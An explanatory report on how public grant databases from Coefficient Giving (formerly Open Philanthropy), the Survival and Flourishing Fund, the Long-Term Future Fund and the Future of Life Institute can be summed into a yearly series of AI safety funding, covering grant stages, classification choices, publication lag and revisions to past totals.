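# Grant Databases as a Record of AI Safety Funding Over Time

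## How a grant gets from a donor to a database

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. Companies, universities and governments pay for part of this work. A small group of philanthropic funders has paid for much of the rest, and several of them publish lists of their grants. Anyone can add up the grants by year and plot the totals to estimate how much philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown since 2015.

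Grant databases can give only a rough total for AI safety funding over time, and anyone adding up the grants must first make several decisions. Funders did not build the databases as financial accounts. The post *EA Funds has a public grants database* gives two reasons for publishing that one, which are to be accountable to donors and to show applicants what kinds of project get funded. A row in a database may record money already paid or a planned grant that could still fall through.

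Most of the data comes from four funders. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The other three are the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

### The stages of a grant

SFF's 2025 grant to the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI development, is a good example to trace because SFF published the grant's parts separately.

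First the donor sets a budget, which can leave a date and an amount on the public record but is a poor predictor of the final total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that its 2025 round, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, would distribute $10 million to $20 million, but the round distributed $34.33 million. The *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page lists both the estimate and the result for most rounds, and every round from the second half of 2022 through 2024 also finished above the top of its estimate.

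Next, evaluators investigate the applicants. SFF uses outside "Recommenders", of whom there were twelve in 2025. For each applicant, a Recommender writes a marginal utility function, a curve of how much good they think each additional dollar would do. Tallinn sets similar curves for how far to defer to each Recommender. Software simulates how the money would be divided based on these curves, the Recommenders discuss the results and adjust their curves, and the round ends with a sum for each applicant. At Coefficient Giving, staff investigate applicants. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a typical investigation takes one to three months and around 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. Very little information from this stage appears in the public lists.

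The next step is setting the amount. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project. Of this, $1,530,000 came from the main panel of Recommenders, $361,000 from a smaller panel focused on freedom, and $144,000 from an average of all the Recommenders' curves. A third panel, focused on fairness, gave nothing.

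That figure is a *recommendation*, meaning that a grant-evaluating body has advised a donor to give a stated sum. The donor may still change, delay or drop the grant. A *commitment* is a funder's own decision or promise to give a stated sum, whether or not the funder has paid any of it yet.

At Coefficient Giving, the difference between recommending a grant and making one is mostly legal. Its staff approve a grant and then formally recommend it to a separate entity, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which carries out its own checks and pays. Over 99.5% of the grants that staff conditionally approved were later funded, so it is reasonable to treat them as commitments. SFF's recommendations are less firm. The fund warned in 2025 that some might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to finalize. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder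 Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform that funds projects, records that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation to fund one researcher three days after publishing it. The researcher had already received part of the money, but he no longer appears among that year's recommendations.

After approval, the parties sign an agreement. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grant's effective date is by default the day the last party signs. Most grants also have a termination date, by which the recipient must have spent the money or "formally committed" it. Readers comparing several of these documents could misread that phrase, which in Coefficient Giving's paperwork refers to the recipient's contracts with suppliers and others, not to the funder's promise.

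Payment comes next. A *disbursement* is money actually paid to the recipient. The $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project splits into three parts. SFF had already awarded $95,000 as a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that one of SFF's "Speculators" can approve from a personal budget before a round ends. Another $500,000 was a Matching Pledge, which Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. To collect the full pledge, the project would need $500,000 from other donors if Tallinn matched each outside dollar with a dollar, or $1 million if he matched it with 50 cents. The remaining $1,440,000 was awaiting payment.

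The whole round was similar. When SFF published the $34.33 million total, recipients had received $6.15 million, less than a fifth of it. About $18.5 million was awaiting distribution, and $9.7 million depended on matching donations.

At Coefficient Giving, the median wait from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for US nonprofits and for individuals, and 76 days for universities outside the United States. Grants with several payments can take longer to set up, and the later instalments may arrive well after the first.

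The recipient then spends the money, often over a year or more. A US charity reports its spending in an annual tax return, but the return covers its whole budget, so an outsider usually cannot tell from it how one grant was spent.

Finally, a row appears in a public list. On the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage, the row for this grant gives the round ("SFF-2025"), the source (Tallinn), the amount ("$1,535,000 +$500,000", with a mark for the pledge), the charity receiving the money and the purpose ("General support"). It has no day or month, and no record of payments. Coefficient Giving usually adds a row within a few months of making a grant, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, though it sometimes waits for the recipient's own announcement, and some rows group several similar grants. A few grants never appear. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant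 pages* gave three reasons: safety (for instance, where a government harasses charities), privacy, and the risk of helping a grantee's political opponents prepare.

The date that a database attaches to a grant is its *award date*. It usually lies near the decision and not near the payment.

| Stage | Date it can leave | Amount it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Donor sets a budget | Date of the announcement | A planned total, often a range |
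| Evaluators investigate | Application date, rarely public | The sum requested, rarely public |
| Funder approves or evaluators recommend | Decision date or round label | The approved or recommended sum |
| Parties sign an agreement | Effective date and termination date | The sum in the contract |
| Funder pays | One date per instalment | One sum per instalment |
| Recipient spends | The recipient's financial year | Total spending from all sources |
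| Row appears in a list | Award date; sometimes only a year or half-year | Usually one sum for the whole grant |

Rows from different funders can look alike even though the funders publish them at different stages of this process. Coefficient Giving asks recipients to keep a grant quiet until it has paid them, and only then confirms that the grant is public, so its rows normally appear after the first payment. SFF publishes its rows when it announces the recommendations, before most of the money has been paid.

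### The four funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of the money. Program staff find and investigate grants, and senior staff approve them. Open Philanthropy's published grants go back to 2012, and those for AI safety to 2015. AI safety is one of its dozen or so *cause areas*, the subject categories that a funder or an analyst assigns to grants. In an outside tally of the public lists, last updated in January 2025, its median AI safety grant was $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million. A mean more than six times the median implies that a few very large grants make up much of the money. The largest grants have grown since then, and Manifund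 gives a range of $12,000 to $160 million.

SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that had received the money from Tallinn. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It organizes applications and evaluations, and donors use the results to decide where their money goes. Tallinn has been the main donor throughout, though some early rows list others, such as the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. The Recommenders change from round to round, and *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* states that the funders "always have final say". The same outside tally put SFF's median AI safety grant at $100,000. The average has probably risen since, because the 2025 round made 88 recommendations worth about $390,000 each, though not all of them were for AI safety.

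The LTFF, by contrast, was a pool that anyone could donate to. It started in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, and later became part of that charity's EA Funds program. Its managers mostly worked elsewhere in the field and made grants part-time. *Closing the LTFF*, the managers' August 2026 announcement, describes this as a deliberate choice to rely on people who do the kind of work the fund supports. The LTFF backed individuals and new projects, often with sums smaller than Open Philanthropy would typically handle, and its median AI safety grant in the outside tally was $25,000. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, so it accounts for many rows in any combined list but a small part of the money. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants of a similar size, typically $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA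 Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

Some of the LTFF's money came from other funders rather than directly from individual donors. Open Philanthropy gave to it, and SFF's list includes $1,417,000 for the LTFF in the second half of 2021. Giving money to another funder, which then uses it to make its own grants, is called *regranting*. The same dollars can therefore appear in two lists, once as a large grant to a fund and again as many small grants from that fund.

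FLI, which Tallinn co-founded in 2014, is an advocacy and research nonprofit that also gives grants. It began making grants in 2015, when Elon Musk donated $10 million for AI safety research. A cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million in 2021 left it with far more money than you would guess from its grant lists. FLI chooses the recipients itself and does not accept unsolicited requests outside its open programs. Its page for 2025, published in July 2026, lists eight grants of $129,000 to $2.3 million, too few for a useful median.

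### From a list to a yearly curve

Turning these lists into a time series takes four steps.

1. Choose the rows.
2. Choose a date for each row.
3. Choose an amount for each row.
4. Add up the amounts by year.

The total for a year *y* is T(y) = Σ aᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount for row *i* and the sum covers every chosen row dated in *y*. Only the first three steps need judgment, since the fourth is arithmetic.

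An analyst first has to decide which grants count as AI safety. Some funders sort their grants by subject, but SFF's list has no column for cause area, and the stated purpose of most grants is "General support". Its grants from the first half of 2022 include $389,000 for Convergent Research, which sets up science organizations, and $20,000 for a cave exploration society. The analyst therefore has to judge each grant or each organization individually. With regranting, the analyst also has to leave out either the grant to the fund or the grants the fund then made, to avoid counting the same money twice.

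Most people use the date listed in the database. This is the award date where there is one, and at SFF a label such as "SFF-2021-H2", which is precise enough for a yearly total but little else. Amounts are less straightforward than they look, because a single sum can include a conditional pledge or money for several years of work.

Three rows show how much the choices can change a total. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, $25.6 million in 2025 to cover three years. SFF recommended $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project in 2025 and $1,417,000 for the LTFF in 2021. Counting every sum in full in its award year gives totals of $1.4 million for 2021 and $27.6 million for 2025. Dividing the BlueDot grant evenly over 2025, 2026 and 2027, at about $8.5 million a year, lowers the 2025 total to $10.6 million. Also leaving out the AI Futures Project's conditional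 pledge lowers it to $10.1 million. Dropping the LTFF row, because the LTFF's own list already covers how that money was spent, lowers the 2021 total to zero.

All of these totals are valid. Counting the BlueDot grant in 2025 shows when donors made their decisions, while the lower figure better shows how much the field could spend that year.

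## Coefficient Giving's database, formerly Open Philanthropy's

Coefficient Giving's public list affects the yearly curve more than the other three lists combined. For 2025, Manifund found $409.3 million of grants in the two Coefficient funds that hold most of its AI work. That year SFF recommended $34.33 million, the LTFF's database shows about $1.2 million, and FLI's page lists about $7.1 million. A 10% error in Coefficient Giving's total is therefore about as large as the other three totals combined. Errors of that size occur because Coefficient Giving keeps adding and changing rows long after a year ends.

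### What a row contains

Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy kept a single database for all its cause areas. It described the contents as "grants and impact investments we have recommended", so a row could be an investment in a company or a gift to a charity. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a saved copy of the database's downloadable file, has five fields: the name of the grant, the organization, the focus area (Open Philanthropy's term for a cause area), the amount and the date. It has no field for a grant's duration, payments or conditions.

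Much of that detail was on the pages behind the rows. Open Philanthropy's *Grants database* (2022) invited visitors to click through to the reasoning behind each grant and, in some cases, to updates on progress. According to Coefficient Giving, it produced a page with a short summary for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, and then stopped. At least one slightly later row also has a summary. Longterm Wiki, which copies Coefficient Giving's rows and their text, lists *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, dated September 2025, at $28,675,000. Only the summary mentions that the grant covers three years. For newer rows without a summary, readers will often have to find the recipient's own announcement to learn how long a grant lasts.

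Good Ventures publishes a parallel list, whose "Date of Award" column gives only the month and year, such as 11/2020. The list allows several topics per grant, so a fertility research grant to the University of New South Wales appears under both "Scientific Research" and "Transformative Basic Science". Grants that Open Philanthropy recommended appear in both lists, so an analyst should use only one.

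The month in the date column could refer to any of several steps between staff approval and payment. According to Open Philanthropy, collecting the recipient's details took about a week for a simple grant and a few weeks for a university or a foreign recipient. The outside foundation's approval typically took around a month more, and sometimes three to six months or longer. A grant that staff approved in October could therefore be dated that year or the next. This matters little for a small grant in May, but a single large grant near the end of December can visibly change the annual totals on a chart.

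Amounts are less fixed than dates. Open Philanthropy went back and edited rows after publishing them, and four of the rows copied by Longterm Wiki show different ways in which the number in the amount field can mislead:

- *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* describes three grants totalling $408,971 for research that Owain Evans led on whether AI models know facts about their own situation. The amount field shows $444,000, about 9% more, and a note at the end states that the amount "was updated in September 2025". Open Philanthropy changed the number and left the old sum in the text.
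- *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* has a note that the amount had changed to reflect $700 that came back in September 2020. The text also mentions offers to applicants who had not yet accepted, and promises a total once Open Philanthropy knew who the recipients were.
- *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* is a grant of £845,790 to a training program for engineers. The dollar figure, $1,037,061, depends on the exchange rate on the day of conversion, and this amount changed too, in May 2025.
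- *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* describes "two grants totaling $130,050", but its amount field shows $89,000. The second grant probably has a row of its own. Anyone who replaced the amount with the total in the text would then count part of the money twice.

None of these corrections would visibly change a yearly total, but because of them, two people who download the list a year apart can get different sums for the same past year without either having made a mistake.

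In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from older pages, as it explained at the time. The amounts and focus areas stayed, so totals were unaffected, but it became harder to check whether a person with an Open Philanthropy grant also had one from another funder.

### From "potential risks from advanced AI" to a fund

For about ten years, Open Philanthropy filed its AI safety grants under the focus area "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it announced that its program areas had become funds that other donors could support (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The AI program became the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. Each fund now has its own database, replacing the single list with a focus-area column.

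The new label also applies to old rows. Longterm Wiki's copy of the 2022 Apart Research row is labeled "Navigating Transformative AI" at the top, but the summary below still places the grant within "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". An analyst can handle that part of the change by treating the two names as equivalent.

Grants that sat under other labels are harder to deal with. Open Philanthropy had a separate program, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building (GCR Capacity Building), which paid for training, events and career support for people who might work on AI safety, biosecurity and similar risks. Apart Research's 2022 grant for hackathons on AI alignment came from the AI program, but *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, a $161,280 grant for the same kind of event, is labeled "Global Catastrophic Risks". Someone who filtered on the AI label alone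 would conclude that the support had stopped. The £845,790 for the engineer training program was also a capacity-building grant, though its stated purpose was to prepare people for technical work on AI alignment.

When the programs became funds, Coefficient Giving split the capacity-building work between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund (GCR Opportunities). GCR Opportunities also supports effective altruism groups and work that cuts across several risks. Some of its grants are for AI safety, and some have little to do with AI.

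The AI fund covers more than technical research. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records a grant of $11,510,081 over two years to a think tank that works on standards, the governance of computing power, and international agreements. Most people would call this AI safety in the broad sense, but a tally of technical research funding should leave it out.

These changes create a problem for anyone who joins an old file to the new lists. Suppose an analyst uses a file saved in early 2025, filtered on the old AI label, for the years up to 2024, and the fund's own list for 2025. Some of the apparent growth in 2025 will come from capacity-building grants that the old label left out. Taking every year from the current fund lists is safer. According to Coefficient Giving, each list includes the "vast majority" of the grants that fund has made throughout its history.

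A fund's total also no longer measures what Moskovitz and Tuna gave. Open Philanthropy directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all causes, and by November 2025 it had directed more than twice that amount for the year.

### What Coefficient Giving publishes, and how late

Coefficient Giving now usually takes a few months to publish a grant. Under the older policy, the communications team drafted a description before a grant became public, the staff member who had investigated the grant reviewed it, and sometimes the recipient did too. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that a backlog sometimes delayed pages. Dropping the summaries in 2025 removed some of these steps, so grants should now appear in the database sooner, but the 2026 figures below show no sign of this.

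Some entries are not ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving may list contracts, especially for research that anyone can use. Investments increasingly complicate the record. Manifund reports that in October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to Manifund, the foundation's own page lists expected investments of hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Analysts will need to check whether such a deal appears as an AI investment, a grant to the foundation, or both.

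The number of rows is a poor guide to the number of grants. Open Philanthropy had formally recommended more than 3,500 grants by the time it described its approval process, and nearly all of them went ahead. Longterm Wiki's copy has about 2,600 Coefficient Giving grants. The difference of roughly 900 need not be secret grants, because some entries cover several grants, as with the three for Evans's research, and the copy may be missing rows.

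Outsiders don't know how much AI funding goes unpublished, as Manifund said in the notes to an earlier edition of its bulletin and repeats in the current one. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for withholding a grant from publication included the risk of helping the recipient's political opponents, so grants for contentious policy work may be more likely to be missing than grants for technical research.

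### Yearly totals

The outside tally from January 2025 puts the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's list at about $336 million in total, including about $46 million for 2023. The annual totals in its chart, which starts in 2015, vary widely because it counts large multi-year grants in full in the year of the award. The 2021 total, for example, includes all of a five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

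Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the sums the funder committed to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" from 2024 onward. Manifund's figures come from filtering the public lists by year.

| Year | Total | Who computed it, and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $46m | Outside tally, January 2025 | AI safety grants in the public list |
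| 2024 | $168m | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351m | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | The same |
| 2025 | $324.3m | Manifund, October 2026 | 189 public grants, Navigating Transformative AI |
| 2025 | $85.0m | Manifund, October 2026 | 43 public grants, GCR Opportunities |
| 2026, full year | over $1bn | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | Its own projection, same scope as 2024 and 2025 |
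| 2026, part year | $240.6m | Manifund, October 2026 | 75 public grants, Navigating Transformative AI |
| 2026, part year | $46.3m | Manifund, October 2026 | 13 public grants, GCR Opportunities |

The table's scope changes between 2023 and 2024, so its figures for those years may not be comparable. Taken at face value, the rise from $46 million to $168 million means that giving grew 3.7 times in a year. If the 2023 tally left out capacity-building grants, as a filter on the old AI label would, part of that rise is fieldbuilding money the funder was already giving in 2023. The funder's figures for 2024 and 2025 share a definition, so the doubling between them is much more reliable.

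Coefficient Giving's three AI figures exclude biosecurity, which it reports separately at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and more than $150 million for 2026 by September. It is slightly less clear whether the projection of over $1 billion also excludes biosecurity. In the September post, the projection directly follows the AI totals, but Manifund's bulletin describes $1 billion going to "catastrophic risks" in 2026, which would normally include biosecurity. Even if the $150 million were part of the $1 billion, AI giving would still be more than twice the 2025 total.

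### A year of growth that looks like a fall

Someone who downloads both fund lists in mid-October 2026 will find totals of $409.3 million for 2025 and $286.9 million for 2026, a fall of 30%. The 2026 total leaves out the last eleven weeks of the year, but scaling it up in proportion to the days elapsed gives about $364 million, which is still 11% below 2025.

Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. The grants on the public lists for the whole year to date, including policy grants and grants unrelated to AI, total $65 million less than that.

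The real gap must be larger. In the week of 10 July, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded a month earlier to do AI alignment research. Resolution confirmed the sum in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Since the announcement came in July, the August figure presumably doesn't include this money. The two figures total at least $512 million by the end of August, and the public lists showed only 56% of that in mid-October.

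Manifund searched for the Resolution grant and did not find it in the public database. Two other grants that Coefficient Giving had named in September were also absent:

- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical research lab;
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages other mathematicians to work on AI safety.

These three missing grants total more than $240 million. Adding them to the public total gives about $527 million, which turns a 30% fall into a 29% rise. Coefficient Giving also announced a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Manifund does not list this grant as missing, so it may already be in the database.

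Coefficient Giving described all three grants in a public post, so it is not hiding them, and the missing rows look like ordinary lateness. The Redwood and Tsimerman grants had been public for less than two months when Manifund updated its bulletin on 1 November, well within "a few months". The Resolution grant had been public for almost four months, and the delay cannot be due to waiting for the recipient's announcement, which came in July. Processing may be slower for a large grant to an organization that is only weeks old, but this is hard to know from outside.

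The Resolution grant is about 600 times the size of the median grant in the outside tally. Coefficient Giving reports that most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. In earlier years, a few grants entered late would usually have left the total a few million dollars short, but now they can change whether the chart shows funding rising or falling.

The average grant size in the public lists is another clue. The 2025 lists have 232 grants averaging about $1.8 million, and the 2026 lists have 88 averaging about $3.3 million. The total fell entirely because fewer grants are listed. Some of the drop in the number of grants could be real, since Coefficient Giving has been making bigger grants and in September passed its career-transition funding program to BlueDot Impact. But that handover came too late in the year to explain much of the drop.

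### Why acceleration makes the lag worse

A constant reporting delay distorts the data more when giving is speeding up. For example, if every grant took exactly four months to reach the public list, an analyst who downloaded the list on 31 October would see only the grants made through the end of June.

If the funder commits $30 million every month, the list shows $180 million of the $300 million committed so far, or 60%. If it commits $30 million a month through June and $90 million a month from July, the list still shows $180 million, but the total is $540 million, so the list includes only a third of it.

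The two downloads are identical. An analyst who knew from past years that an October list is about 60% complete would estimate both totals at $300 million, which is right in the steady case and $240 million too low in the second. Coefficient Giving's 2026 looks much more like the second case, because it committed more in August than in all of 2025. The section on the largest funder covers why giving accelerated.

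### When the scopes explain the gap

The evidence of missing money is weaker for 2025. Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which is $26.7 million more than the $324.3 million in the whole Navigating Transformative AI list. Manifund takes this as a sign that the database understates AI giving, but each figure includes grants that the other leaves out.

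Let P be the policy grants in the Navigating Transformative AI list, which Coefficient Giving's wording seems to exclude, and let F be the AI fieldbuilding grants in the GCR Opportunities list, which its wording seems to include. The public list then holds 324.3 − P + F million dollars of the kind of grant that the $351 million measures, and the missing amount M, in millions, is

M = 351 − (324.3 − P + F) = 26.7 + P − F.

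If the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy grant was awarded in 2025, it alone makes P at least $11.5 million. F could be anywhere from $0 to $85 million. If F is $0, at least $38 million is missing. If F is $40 million and P is $11.5 million, the public lists would total slightly more than Coefficient Giving says it committed, which could happen if the lists and its stated total use different dates for the same grants. Finding out which case is closer to the truth would require reading and classifying the 43 rows in the second list.

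For 2026, the same calculation shows a gap that no choice of scope can explain. The assumptions most favorable to the public list are that P is 0 and that all of GCR Opportunities counts as AI fieldbuilding. Under those assumptions, the list totals $286.9 million against at least $512 million in commitments, so at least $225 million is missing.

This also means that $409.3 million is best read as an upper limit on the public AI money for 2025. Manifund uses it as Coefficient Giving's total for the year, in a table it describes as a rough summary. That is reasonable for applicants who want to know which funders are large, but comparing it with Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 would overstate the growth in giving as 144%. Under the funder's own consistent definition, giving grew by 109%.

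### Old years keep changing

*Back-dating* means adding a grant to a database with an award date in an earlier period, which changes past totals. It happens every year because Coefficient Giving publishes grants several months after making them. A grant made in November 2025 and published in March 2026 goes into the 2025 total. Manifund notes that its 2025 and 2026 counts still grow in this way. In the first half of October 2026, for example, the number of 2026 grants in GCR Opportunities rose from 12 to 13 and their total from $45.1 million to $46.3 million.

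Over the same two weeks, the Navigating Transformative AI list stayed at 75 grants for 2026. At its 2025 rate, the fund would have made about seven grants in that time. Coefficient Giving may add rows in batches, in which case a list can look complete for weeks and then grow suddenly.

Past totals can also fall. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for GCR Opportunities dropped 12%, from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Back-dating can only raise a total, so it can't explain the drop. Manifund guesses that Coefficient Giving changed the dates of some grants or moved them to another category. Coefficient Giving could also have corrected an amount or removed a row.

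Each of these would affect the yearly curve differently. If a $12 million grant moved from GCR Opportunities to the AI fund, the combined total for 2025 would not change. If its date moved from December 2025 to January 2026, $12 million would shift from the 2025 total to the 2026 total. If Coefficient Giving removed it, the money would disappear from the series. The totals alone cannot show which of these happened, but comparing a copy of the list from before the drop with one from after would settle it in a few minutes.

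### Using the list

The most useful habit is to save the full list from each fund's page on a regular schedule, with the date in the file name. Totals alone are not enough. An analyst can match the rows in different copies by recipient and title, then sort the differences into new grants, removals, and changes to dates, amounts or funds. Quarterly copies would catch most of these differences. Old copies that other people saved, such as the one on DataHub, can extend the record backwards if their dates are known.

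Researchers can also use saved copies to measure the lag, by dividing a quarter's total three months after it ended by the total for the same quarter in a copy saved a year later. If the list showed $40 million at three months and $100 million a year later, it was 40% complete at three months. Ratios from several quarters give a range. That range needs wide margins in a year when giving changes quickly, for the reason shown in the invented example above. Very large grants should be left out of the ratios because a single one can dominate a quarter's total.

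Until someone measures the lag, it is sensible to treat at least the last four quarters as incomplete and to draw them differently from the rest of the chart. The 2025 totals were still changing in October 2026, so even four quarters may be too few.

An analyst can add large grants that the funder or recipient has announced by hand, marked as not yet in the database. The analyst then has to delete each hand entry when the grant's row appears, and should check the row's date, which may not match the month of the announcement. The funder's own yearly figures belong on the chart as a separate line, because appending them to the public totals would mix two definitions and create a jump where they meet.

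A chart drawn this way in mid-October 2026 would have a bar of $409.3 million for 2025, labelled with the download date, and a pale, unfinished bar of $286.9 million for 2026. A hatched block of $240 million for Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman would appear above the unfinished bar, and Coefficient Giving's own figure of more than $1 billion for the full year would appear well above both.

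## The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute

Adding the other three funders would barely change the height of those bars. They are still worth examining because each funder's total depends on its own circumstances, such as the price of a cryptocurrency or friction inside a parent charity, and the resulting changes are easy to mistake for changes in the field.

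### What a row means at SFF

Each row in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list is a recommendation for one organization in one round, but SFF has changed how it lists shares from different funders. The list for the first half of 2020 has three rows for the online forum LessWrong: $290,000 from SFF's own charitable account, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb. In the 2026 round, a single row holds both donors' shares. The row for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme, has "$9,000 and $306,000" in the amount column. A spreadsheet that reads only the first number would record about 3% of the money.

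Removing duplicates can also delete real grants. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, has two rows in the first half of 2023, for $2,028,000 and $1,063,000, and keeping only one row per recipient per round would drop one of them. Recipients also change their names. The $3,247,000 for the "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)" in 2023 went to the group now called METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own.

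Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the rounds, acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not processed some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. According to Manifund, the company does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The 2026 rows therefore list only the evaluators' recommendations that the company agreed to pass on.

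Each row is dated only by its round. SFF labeled rounds by quarter in 2019, by half-year from 2020 to 2023, and by year since 2024. SFF says a round takes six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF announced the results on 30 September. An applicant who missed the April deadline could still receive a Speculation Grant within weeks, but would have to wait for the next round to be considered for a larger sum. The label shows when evaluators considered an applicant, which may not be the year the first money arrived.

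### The S-Process

SFF calls its evaluation method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Roughly, the software gives each Recommender an imaginary budget and sends each dollar to the applicant for whom it would do the most good, according to that Recommender's curves. For example, if a Recommender rates lab A's first $100,000 at 10 points per dollar and its next $100,000 at 4, and rates lab B's at 8 and 6, the software would give $100,000 of a $300,000 budget to A and the rest to B. After the software combines the Recommenders' simulated choices, Tallinn can adjust the results. SFF calls its panels "tracks" and treats the average of everyone's curves as an extra, simulated evaluator.

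Nobody votes against an applicant in this system, so a few enthusiastic Recommenders can be enough to secure funding. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in 2025, of which $1,561,000 came from the three people on the Freedom Track. The simulated evaluator, by contrast, favors applicants with broad support. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown, it accounted for $676,000 of FAR AI's $919,000.

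Because the Recommenders change between rounds, the amount a recipient gets can vary widely. The AI Policy Institute got $142,000 in the 2024 round and $1,635,000 in the 2025 round, and does not appear in the 2026 rows. These differences are weak evidence about the institute's work.

The size of a whole round isn't fixed in advance either. SFF planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on the Freedom Track in each of 2025 and 2026, but its Recommenders directed $13.99 million the first year and $31.22 million the second.

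### SFF's yearly totals

SFF's homepage has a bar chart of its annual totals. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* has a February 2026 copy, which covers 2019 to 2025, and Manifund gives $64 million for 2026. The eight totals add up to $216 million, which matches the all-time total SFF claims.

SFF has also announced a total for most rounds. The table compares the chart with the sum of those totals, using the amount SFF expected to distribute. The 2019 to 2024 announcements are on an SFF page that lists its rounds in order.

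| Year | SFF's chart | Sum of announced rounds | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2m | $2.0m | None, though the rows for 2019 add up to only $1.8m |
| 2020 | $5m | $5.4m | Rounding |
| 2021 | $20m | $19.4m | Unexplained, but small |
| 2022 | $16m | $18.1m | Unexplained |
| 2023 | $33m | $42.3m | The announcements include another program's grants |
| 2024 | $41m | $24.0m | The chart includes grants made outside the rounds |
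| 2025 | $35m | $34.9m | Rounding |
| 2026 | $64m | $63.6m | Rounding; three small rounds are still to come |

The two series agree closely in five of the eight years but differ enough in 2022, 2023 and 2024 to change the shape of the curve.

In 2023 the difference comes from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that ran at the same time as SFF's second round of the year. According to SFF's announcement of the results, the programs had different Recommenders but similar applicants, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both. At his request, SFF included $9.62 million of Lightspeed grants in the announcement. Without those grants, the 2023 announcements total $32.7 million, in line with the chart. The homepage rows also leave out Lightspeed.

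In 2024 the difference comes from the Initiative Committee, which consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, and makes grants without taking applications. Its 28 rows for 2024 add up to $16.6 million, including $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Together with the $24.0 million from the rounds, that makes $40.6 million, which again fits the chart.

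These two details reverse the direction of the curve in two places. The chart shows a rise from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, but with Lightspeed included, 2023 is slightly higher. The chart then shows a fall to $35 million in 2025, entirely because the Initiative Committee has no rows for that year. The S-Process rounds alone rose 46%, from $24.0 million to $34.9 million. The committee may have made no grants in 2025, or SFF may not have published them, since the homepage warns that the latest recommendations might be missing.

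A total of the money these donors gave should include both Lightspeed and the committee, but an estimate of how much outside applicants could compete for should leave out the committee, because nobody could apply to it.

The 2022 discrepancy is harder to explain. The homepage rows for that year add up to $18.2 million, close to the announced $18.1 million, but the chart shows a different total. SFF does not explain the difference. My best guess is that some of the recommendations never became grants, and that SFF corrected the chart but not the rows.

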